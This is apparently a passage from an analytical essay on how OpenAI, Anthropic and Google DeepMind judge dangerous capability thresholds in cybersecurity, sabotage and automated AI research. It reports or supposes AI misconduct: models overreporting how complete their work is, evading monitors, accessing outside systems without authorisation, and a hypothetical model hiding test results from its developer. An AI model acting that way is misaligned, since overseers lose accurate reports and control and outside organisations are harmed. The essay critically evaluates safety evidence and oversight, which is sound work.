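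Astra's failure on all seven Elite challenges is good evidence that it cannot break these targets reliably, but not that it can never break one. A model that could solve a third of such challenges would still fail seven in a row about 6% of the time, and one that could solve a tenth would do so almost half the time. Irregular's difficulty forecasts were also not very accurate, as both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones.

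Some of the 86 successes are serious. In a widely used open-source database system, Astra found a zero-day that would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. In its summary of Irregular's work, OpenAI mentions another that let anybody read and change the data in a popular cloud database without logging in. In a third case, an app on an up-to-date phone could alter or delete text messages when it only had permission to read them. These results add to the evidence for "many" because they come from several kinds of real products.

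### Whether the two findings conflict

OpenAI found that Astra broke hardened targets, but Irregular saw no success against fully hardened ones. Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened", but the term probably excludes the target in one of its challenges, where Astra took over a common browser's JavaScript engine with the sandbox switched off. Irregular didn't count this as a complete break-in because, as it notes, an attacker would also need to escape the sandbox under ordinary settings.

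In OpenAI's trial, Astra escaped the sandbox in the official release of a browser. If Irregular uses "fully hardened" to mean that the standard protections are on, OpenAI saw Astra do something that Irregular never saw. If Irregular means something stricter, the companies are describing different targets and do not disagree.

Even on the first interpretation, an obvious explanation is that a longer search finds more zero-days. OpenAI's experts let Astra work on one browser for 41 hours in total, with dozens of helpers, the highest reasoning setting and web access. Irregular tested without internet access and had 226 challenges to get through, so it probably put much less effort into each.

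I think the two findings are compatible. OpenAI showed that Astra can break a hardened target with a lot of effort, and Irregular showed that it does not do so routinely.

OpenAI's own definition requires a model to be able to break "many" hardened systems, and a model that could do so would probably have broken at least one of Irregular's. Given the evidence available in September, it would have been fairer to write that Astra probably met the zero-day condition than to state it as fact.

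### The UK institute's hardest network

The best test of the new-attack condition came in the autumn. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how three OpenAI models performed on a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish. AISI tests frontier models for the British government and does not sell any products.

AISI's earlier ranges were easier. The Last Ones, which Claude Mythos Preview finished in April, is a 32-step attack on a small company network in which AISI deliberately included a weak route. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that human professionals typically need about 20 hours for it. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, according to AISI. A later version of Mythos Preview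 succeeded six times out of ten. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, this version was also the first model to beat Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems on its own once somebody had gained access to the network. It also warned that its test ranges at the time had no defensive software or staff to respond to an attack, and that models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

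Zero Energy was supposed to be much harder. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate parts for office work, administration and research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and software on each machine that automatically looks for attacks. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Nobody deliberately planted a route in, and the only guidance the models got was their goal of gaining administrative control of the research part.

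| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9 notes that some coverage compared this time with the five months AISI had spent building the test, rather than with the time people take to pass it. AISI has not published a time for human attackers on Zero Energy, so nobody can tell how much faster the model is than a person.

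If the model's true success rate on this network were below about 78%, it would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding in all twelve runs. That makes the result much more reliable than Mythos Preview's 3 in 10. But all twelve runs were on one network with the same defences, so they provide little evidence of how the model would do against different ones.

How the models got in may matter more than their success rate. AISI observed them forming hypotheses about the defences, running experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its ranges before. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

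### What the simulation leaves out

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, as is usual for measuring capability, so the results do not show what a member of the public could get them to do.

AISI meant the models to start outside the company's inner network and break through its outer machines first, but an error in the router's settings let them reach protected internal services straight away. They still had no passwords, but in effect they started with a foothold that a real attacker would have to gain. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

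Zorz also reports that AISI had to switch off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards login details, because they did not work well on simulated machines. This may have helped the models, whose task was to obtain an administrator's login secret. Zorz adds that the software lacked updates issued from September onwards, although the models had no internet access to look up newly published flaws.

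The largest omission from Zero Energy is security staff. It had automatic defences, but no human or AI defenders to notice an intruder and remove it. A model that takes 15 hours and generates a lot of detectable activity can succeed there and still fail against a company that monitors its network at night. Irregular's results give some reason to think this matters. In its shorter exercises, Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. At evasion it succeeded only 52% of the time, practically the same as Sol's 51%.

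Other omissions made the network harder to attack. It had no employees to deceive, no cloud services and no forgotten old machines, all of which give real attackers more ways in. It was also smaller than most company networks, so a model had less to search but fewer weak points to find. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools, larger budgets or a human partner could improve on it.

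### Whether the models are Critical

AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models, and Thesis9 reports that AISI pointed to the new-attack condition in particular. The results meet most of that condition. The models had only a high-level goal and no prepared route to follow, and AISI considered their research original. Zero Energy was hardened by the standards of many real companies, even though it lacked some Windows protections.

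The "from start to finish" part of the condition fits least well, because the router error let the models skip the first stage of the attack. Irregular's CyScenarioBench partly fills this gap with ten long attack scenarios in which a model has to plan, adapt and recover from its own failures. Astra completed nine of them at least once and succeeded in 59% of its attempts, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, these scenarios are not known to be as well defended as Zero Energy, so no single published test covers the whole condition.

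The case for Critical is still stronger than it was in September. It no longer depends on how many hardened products Astra can break, because a model needs to meet only one of the two conditions, and a government body has now tested the other condition on a network that OpenAI did not design. It is reasonable to say that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have crossed the threshold, though there is some doubt about the opening stage of an attack. Nobody has shown that they could successfully attack a well-defended company whose staff are fighting back, but OpenAI's definition doesn't require that.

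The evidence supports this conclusion more firmly than it supports any conclusion about the biology thresholds. The conclusion that models have reached the High threshold in cybersecurity is firmer still. A model that finds zero-days in browsers, phones and databases has plainly automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice, however "hardened" is defined.

### The missing threshold at Anthropic

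None of this would cross a threshold under Anthropic's policy, because neither the February 2026 version nor the July version has one for cybersecurity.

Two models from the spring show the effect most clearly. Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, and Blockport reports that Anthropic's own testers found it could discover and exploit zero-days in major operating systems when told to. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level in AISI's tests. It was the second model to finish The Last Ones, also in 3 of 10 attempts. By then, OpenAI was treating its leading models as High. Mythos Preview could do roughly the same things, and perhaps more, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for it to cross.

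Under OpenAI's definitions, Anthropic's Mythos Preview would almost certainly have been rated High, because it found zero-days. Counting announcements would therefore be misleading, since it would suggest that only OpenAI's models had become dangerous in cybersecurity. It is harder to say whether Mythos Preview would have been rated Critical. It found zero-days in several major operating systems, which goes some way towards the "many" in OpenAI's definition, but AISI had seen it succeed only against weakly defended networks.

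Anthropic guards against cyber misuse with filters and restricted access, although it has no formal cyber threshold. A company that already protects its models may not need one, particularly if it would be as hard to interpret as OpenAI's. But a threshold commits a company to look for a specific ability and to act if it finds it. Without one, Anthropic can strengthen or relax its cyber safeguards without deciding whether a model has reached a given level.

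AISI expects to test other companies' models. If AISI runs Anthropic's strongest model on Zero Energy, outsiders will be able to compare that model directly with Astra, even if Anthropic has no name for the level it reaches.

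## Autonomy: sabotage and the automation of AI research

The biology and cybersecurity thresholds mostly concern people who use a model to help them cause harm. The two autonomy thresholds concern dangers that can arise without a malicious user. A model could sabotage the work its developer gives it, or it could speed up AI research so much that every other danger arrives before people are ready for it. Misuse filters and customer checks do little about either danger, because both can arise inside the company among well-meaning employees.

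### The conditions for sabotage

Anthropic's sabotage threshold combines three conditions: heavy reliance on the model, extensive access to sensitive assets, and at least a moderate ability to act on its own and in secret. Together, these must make it plausible that the model could irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. The model doesn't need to have this aim, because the definition concerns what it could do "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently".

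For now, Anthropic expects this to apply mainly to models that AI companies use internally. Such a model can influence how the company trains its next models and what evidence it has about their safety. Suppose a model summarises thousands of test results and leaves out the few in which its successor deceived a user. The omission causes no immediate harm, but the company then builds and deploys its next models based on a false belief. Anthropic notes that "irreversible" will generally mean "unnoticed", presumably because staff can undo most sabotage they catch.

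The threshold depends partly on how a model is used, so the same model might meet the conditions if it writes the code that trains its successor, but not if it only answers questions in a chat window. By August 2026, Claude was writing most of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems, according to a news story on the trading platform Webull. An unreleased model can also meet the conditions. Anthropic's August risk report covers two internal models, Model 1 and Model 2, that the company has no plans to release.

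Anthropic writes in its September system card that this threat model "is applicable" to Claude Mythos 5.1 and to some earlier models. This is much more direct than its wording on biological weapons, probably because the definition only requires sabotage to be plausible.

Anthropic's policy recommends that a developer in this position make a strong argument that its models will not carry out such sabotage. As long as the risk is "merely plausible", the argument can be fairly simple and rely on what the models are unable to do. As the risk becomes harder to dismiss, the developer also needs to restrict what each model can reach, review its code, monitor it, and show that it does not tend to deceive, even if it is able to.

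### From "very low" to "low"

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk from the company's summer 2025 models as "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic still rated the risk very low for Claude Mythos Preview, "but higher than for previous models", and warned that it would have to work faster on safeguards to keep risks low. It raised the rating to "low" in its August risk report.

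Anthropic made the change because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain of its arguments for the lower rating, though it believed those arguments probably still held. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Claude was told that it was in an offline simulation, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July. That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

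These incidents are weak evidence that Claude has harmful aims, since the instructions described a simulation. They are better evidence of how well Anthropic detects such incidents. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a batch. The fourth dated from January, and staff found it only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, which is reassuring. But a real break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, which makes it harder to be confident that subtle sabotage would be noticed quickly.

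The contents page of Anthropic's risk report shows how the argument fits together. One of its claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive, meaning present in most situations, and unknown to Anthropic. Four reasons support this claim:

- Experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely.
- Experience with adversarially designed training makes it somewhat unlikely.
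- The training of these particular models makes it somewhat unlikely.
- Anthropic's alignment tests make it unlikely.

Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one only if they could fail separately, and these overlap. If a model could hide its aims well enough to pass the alignment tests, earlier models might have done the same, and their good record would be weaker evidence. Anthropic also lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken several of its reasons at once.

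If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The low rating therefore depends more on Anthropic not having built such a model, or on the model being too weak to do much, than on Anthropic being able to contain it. In tests, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat better than earlier models at hiding its actions from monitors, but Anthropic had also strengthened its monitoring and kept the rating at low.

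### METR's October review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk as low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

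The review was fairly light because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report, without the wider access that Anthropic has since promised to outside evaluators. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process. The review is therefore good evidence about the quality of Anthropic's argument but weaker evidence about the models, since a company can argue badly for a true conclusion.

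METR and Anthropic agree on the rating but weigh the reasons for it differently. If Anthropic has trained its models to have good aims, a more capable model trained the same way might still be safe. But if the models are safe mainly because they are not capable enough, any new release could end the low rating. How long the rating lasts would then depend on how fast the models are improving, which the other autonomy threshold also concerns.

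### Two ways to meet the AI research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has two tests, and meeting either one is enough. A model meets the replacement test if it could do the work of all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers for at most five times the cost. Anthropic meets the pace test if the company as a whole makes two years' worth of normal progress in one year, automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the gain, and the trend seems likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues.

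Zinner points out that the policy distinguishes a doubling of progress from a doubling of researchers' productivity. Progress also depends on computing power for training models and testing ideas. If every researcher worked twice as fast with the same computers, many would end up waiting for experiments to finish.

OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, which requires only the help of a strong mid-career engineer for each researcher, is much easier to reach.

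In September 2026, both companies found that their new models had not crossed these thresholds. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 78% on a test of debugging real research, below the company's threshold for High. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 met neither the replacement test nor the pace test.

Both positions changed in November. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI had placed GPT-6.2 Astra in its High tier for self-improvement, and Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold. The September findings still matter because they show what the companies measure and how close the decision was.

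### Why Mythos 5.1 could not replace the researchers

Anthropic's main evidence on whether Mythos 5.1 could replace its staff was their own experience with the model. They had used it extensively before its release, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. It often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, failed to verify important claims and ignored key instructions. Sometimes it kept repeating an action that was not working, or destroyed its own work.

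A test called CoBench supported this judgment. Anthropic gives the model a snapshot of its systems from a past date, including code, logs, documents and internal messages, and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a full replacement for its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

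CoBench can rule out that a model could replace AI researchers, but it cannot establish that the model could. A model that scored 95% might still be poor at choosing what to research, because somebody has already decided that each problem in the test was worth solving.

METR also tested Mythos 5.1 over ten working days. It relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores and an interview with an employee, and added three tests of its own. The model did much better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 on a constrained version of a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, but METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised its models' training for tasks like this. Mythos 5.1 did worse than experts on an open-ended research task and a test of conceptual reasoning.

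METR expected the model to speed researchers up noticeably, but concluded that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. METR judged the model to be below expert level at deciding what to try when feedback is slow and expensive, which much of research involves.

### How to measure a doubling

For the pace test, Anthropic uses an index that combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Suppose a company's best model used to gain 10 points a year on such an index. In the table, which uses invented scores, something changes in the second year:

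| | Start | After year 1 | After year 2 | After year 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old pace continues | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| One-off jump in year 2 | 100 | 110 | 130 | 140 |
| Pace doubles from year 2 | 100 | 110 | 130 | 150 |

After the second year, a company that made one lucky discovery has the same score as a company that has permanently doubled its pace. Only the third year distinguishes them, and by then a company whose pace had doubled would have spent a year past the threshold without knowing it.

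Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026 and scored clearly above the earlier trend. Later models stayed above the trend by a similar margin, so in September Anthropic interpreted the change as a one-time jump rather than a lasting increase in pace.

METR reached a different conclusion after a longer investigation with access to much of Anthropic's private data. Most of the later debate uses figures from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's internal index, the fast period runs from October 2025 to October 2026, which includes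 the jump in April. The index alone therefore does not rule out Anthropic's interpretation, but METR also had other evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted.

The index is also noisy. Mythos 5.1 scored 162, with a 95% interval from about 158 to 169. Anthropic fixes the score of Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, at 130, so its best models have gained roughly 14 or 15 points a year since then. The interval for Mythos 5.1 is therefore about as wide as nine months of progress. Some of the error affects all the models equally and cancels out in comparisons, but it would still be hard to distinguish a speed-up of 1.8 times from one of 2.2 times.

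The choice of baseline also matters, because a doubling of the pace is much harder to reach if an unusually good year counts as normal. Anthropic's policy requires comparisons with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. Sources differ on the period METR used for comparison. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives it as March 2024 to October 2025, whereas *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives it as the twelve months before October 2025.

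This leaves a lot of room for judgment near the threshold. In August, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the same report. Both statements can be true, and the gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

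### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Even a clear doubling of a company's pace of progress would not show that AI caused it, because the company might have hired more people, bought more computers or had a good idea. Suppose that a new training method doubles the pace in 2025 and its gains would normally end in 2026, but AI assistants find enough further improvements to keep the pace up. AI is then responsible for the whole speed-up in 2026, although it had no part in starting it. Confirming this would require knowing how fast the company would have progressed in 2026 without AI, which nobody can observe.

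Anthropic's real situation may resemble this example. In August, it was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but it believed its models had been "a key factor" in sustaining the faster pace. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October.

If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, and the causes multiply each other, AI alone multiplies the pace by 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues use the same figure. Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.2 to 2.4.

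METR's central estimate of 1.7 meets the threshold on one reading but not on another. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic looked for "a sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration", which could mean that AI alone has to double the pace. The estimate falls short of that. But the policy only requires the overall pace to double and automation to plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase, and on this reading the estimate is high enough. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation or see the redacted evidence, reads the policy this way and argues that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

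#### Why researchers would need to speed up about tenfold

Cotra also argues that doubling the pace of progress implies a much larger change in how researchers work. A model's capabilities depend on how much computing the company uses to train it and how efficiently its methods use that computing. If computing keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which amounts to assuming that better methods normally account for half to two-thirds of progress. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

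Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, researchers must speed up by the square of the desired improvement, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is a speedup of about 10 times. This is close to the figure of about 12 that Anthropic's staff have informally reported for their newest internal models.

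The agreement between the two figures is suggestive, but both are rough. In April, staff had estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which METR suspected was too high. With a fourfold gain, Cotra's model gives an overall speed-up of 1.5 to 1.7 times, which fits Anthropic's estimate at the time of less than 2. But the model assumes that extra work can make up for scarce computing. If the need to run experiments limits progress more than the model assumes, even a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity might not double the pace of progress.

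More code does not reliably mean faster research either. Thomas Kwa of METR considers the case in which work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, so faster coding can raise output only up to a point. For example, if researchers spend half their time coding, instant coding would let them finish at most twice as many projects. If they also produced far more code per project, a count of lines would greatly exaggerate the gain.

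### When the tests run out

Anthropic used to rely heavily on automated tests of AI research skills. Its recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of them, so it did not run them for Mythos 5.1. In August, it said this saturation and early signs of acceleration made it less confident in its finding. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI research skills are also getting harder to measure in publicly available models.

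As the tests saturate, the judgment of Anthropic's staff matters more. They see the models do real work every day and make mistakes that no test would catch, so their view that a model is not close to replacing them deserves some weight. But they are less able to judge how long their work would have taken without the model. They may also be reluctant to conclude that a model can replace them, or keen to report that their company's product is extraordinary. There is no good reason to expect these opposing biases to cancel out.

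METR had raised a similar concern in May 2026, when its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February risk report had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic has given METR much better access since then, but most of the public still cannot check the result, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic withheld it because it might help other AI developers move faster. This is a legitimate reason, since faster AI research is the sort of harm the threshold is about, and publishing the evidence could contribute to it. But the public has to trust METR's judgment on the most important points, and METR itself found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

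### Crossing a threshold by expectation

On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it told them that it had. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic found that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two findings are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count an expected doubling as well as an observed one, and the statement to investors was about where the company's research is heading rather than about a single model.

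A good reason to count expected progress is that benchmarks measure finished models, so by the time they show a faster trend, the research behind it is already over. Anthropic acknowledged to investors that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. But outsiders can hardly check a forecast. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much they will speed up its research, or when, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share.

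The evidence suggests that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled and that AI is responsible for much of the increase, which would meet the pace test as the policy defines it. This is less certain than the finding that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, because it depends on private data and on a guess about what would have happened without AI. The replacement test seems further off, since Anthropic found that even Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its researchers. Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project, now expect a similar milestone in 2027: the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers. Before METR's findings, even the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

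Now that Anthropic has met the threshold, its policy calls for ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments and a complete record of important AI development work. Anthropic plans to use AI to search that record for problems, including suspicious behaviour by its own models. It warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude takes on more of the work. Faster research makes the sabotage problem harder because it gives models more responsibility and access while leaving people less able to follow what they do. In its policy, Anthropic anticipates that AI may by this stage produce much of the analysis behind the company's own risk assessments, and recommends that developers then consider whether their models have manipulated the evidence.

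## Whether companies' threshold decisions can be compared and trusted

Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automating AI research. A month earlier, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Both findings could be right, since research may be speeding up more at one company than at the other. But the companies also define acceleration differently, and each judged itself. In most threshold decisions, the company that sells the model decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

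### Google DeepMind's critical and alert levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, which mark the point where a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set one, the company works out the main ways a model could lead to such harm, then looks for the smallest set of abilities that would be enough to cause it. Version 3.1, from April, has five Critical Capability Levels. The security levels below follow a scale from the research organisation RAND, where higher numbers mean protection against more capable thieves.

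| Area | What a model at the critical level does | Recommended security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
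| AI research, acceleration | Makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
| AI research, automation | Does all the work of "any team" at Google that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

For each critical level, Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold, which draws on test results and expert opinion. A model that passes it might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* records that the February 2026 model passed the alert threshold in cybersecurity without reaching the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro had done the same in November 2025. It also stayed below the critical level for weapons, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). The Argon report adds that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but that people remain involved.

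After an alert, experts assess how close the model is to the critical level, and the company plans a response. If the experts think the model is still far from that level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This is reasonable when the test was too easy, since an alert that every model triggers is useless. But it also means an alert doesn't commit the company to any particular safeguard.

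In April, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels for smaller dangers. One covers weapons attacks that would do "significant but not severe harm". Another covers stealth and situational awareness, a model's ability to get around basic oversight and use what it learns about its own setting. A model reaches this level if, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Failing to rule out the danger therefore counts as reaching this Google level, whereas Anthropic distinguishes between failing to rule out a crossing and finding one.

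### One ability under three policies

In April 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in cybersecurity. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least as good at hacking but got no such rating, because Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

Google DeepMind might have given either model a third answer. As Anterola and colleagues point out, OpenAI defines its threshold by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the harm that would follow. A model that automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice meets OpenAI's High threshold whether or not attackers would use it. Deciding whether it has reached Google DeepMind's level requires estimating how many attackers would use it and how much damage they would do.

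Companies also differ in what follows when a model reaches a threshold. When Google DeepMind decides whether a model at a critical level is safe enough to release, it may take into account that a rival already offers a similar model with weaker safeguards, because its own release then adds less risk. This reasoning is sound for a single decision, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them, and a model released second needs fewer safeguards than the same model released first.

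Jackson and colleagues also list definitions from two other developers. The start-up Magic looks for a tenfold cut in the cost of finding zero-days, and Meta looks for the ability to find flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member of this industry body treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk in its framework. The companies therefore set different thresholds for a risk they all recognize.

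Some companies have reported nothing to compare. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) tabulates what seven developers had published by July 2025. It lists more than ten biology and chemistry tests for Anthropic and none for the R1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Counting announced threshold crossings would make DeepSeek look safer than Anthropic.

### Expected harm as a common measure

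Anterola and colleagues, from Brown University and a French AI safety centre, propose minimum thresholds that would apply to every company. For misuse, they start with the expected harm from each type of attack in a year:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They assume, for example, that criminals make 80 million attempts a year to steal login details, that 10% succeed, and that each success costs $10,000. The expected harm is $80 billion a year. If a model raised the number of attempts to 88 million and the success rate to 11% (both invented numbers), the total would be $96.8 billion, so the model would add $16.8 billion. Adding up these differences over all types of attack gives the model's total effect.

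Anterola and colleagues then multiply the total by an exposure factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for a model that anybody can use through a public service, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 if the company publishes the weights.

The cybersecurity analysis starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It divides this among ten types of attack and estimates that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion. Its benchmark is $1 billion, the damage at which California's SB 53 counts an incident as catastrophic. Restricted access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added cost below that benchmark.

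The estimate leaves out the benefits to defenders, which could be large. About 73% of the added harm comes from simple attacks like phishing, where Anterola and colleagues think AI defences are most mature. Even if defenders stopped all of these attacks, $18 billion of the added harm would remain.

The bigger weakness is the benchmark. One billion dollars is 0.2% of $500 billion, so anything that made cybercrime more than 0.2% worse would exceed it, and nobody could detect a change that small when the total is uncertain by a factor of ten. The law also refers to a single incident, whereas the estimate adds up millions of mostly small ones over a year. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and describe their inputs as illustrative. Their conclusion that public access exceeds the benchmark is robust, but mostly because the benchmark is low.

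Their proposed cyber threshold doesn't depend on these figures. It would require every company to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack, at a rate distinguishable from zero. The computing budget would be fixed and the number of attempts chosen in advance. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts by their count (The Decoder reported 3), and Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, so both would have crossed the threshold.

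To guard against a fluke, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with their method, a single success always puts it above zero, so the condition changes nothing. The number of attempts matters much more. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty.

This threshold would have been useful in April, but by December GPT-6.2 Astra was reliably beating a much harder network, and a test that every leading model passes can't distinguish between them. Anterola and colleagues also propose higher thresholds, up to unaided break-ins against hardened targets, but find that a common version of OpenAI's Critical level is not yet achievable because Google DeepMind and Anthropic have no equivalent.

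#### Why the method fails in biology

Sophisticated biological attacks almost never happen, so the three numbers in the formula (attempts, success rate and typical death toll) can't be observed for them. Experts can estimate what would happen, but they can't check their estimates against real cases as they can with cybercrime.

Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages and multiply the chances of getting through each. Written tests mostly cover the stages that depend on information, where models already do well. There is little evidence on the physical stages, which probably stop most people.

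Their eventual threshold would require a model to multiply the chance of success by some factor, such as two, with the gain coming from the stages that hold people back. They acknowledge that this cannot work yet, because it needs a test that covers the whole process, still has room for higher scores, and has been checked by several companies, and no existing test meets all three conditions. They don't cite the 2025 laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, which measured some of the physical skills directly.

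#### Five times the usual pace

For AI research, they propose a threshold of progress at five times the past trend for at least three months, measured by an index of benchmark scores. They derive it by comparing two companies' definitions. Anthropic's definition uses a doubling of the pace of progress, which yields 12 extra months of progress if it lasts a year. OpenAI's uses a fivefold pace, which yields four extra months of progress each month and so reaches the same gain in three months.

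They apply the test to Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's index, 16 points above Claude Opus 4.5's score from 134 days earlier. That is about 44 points a year, compared with about 16 under the earlier trend, so progress was roughly 2.7 times as fast, well short of five times.

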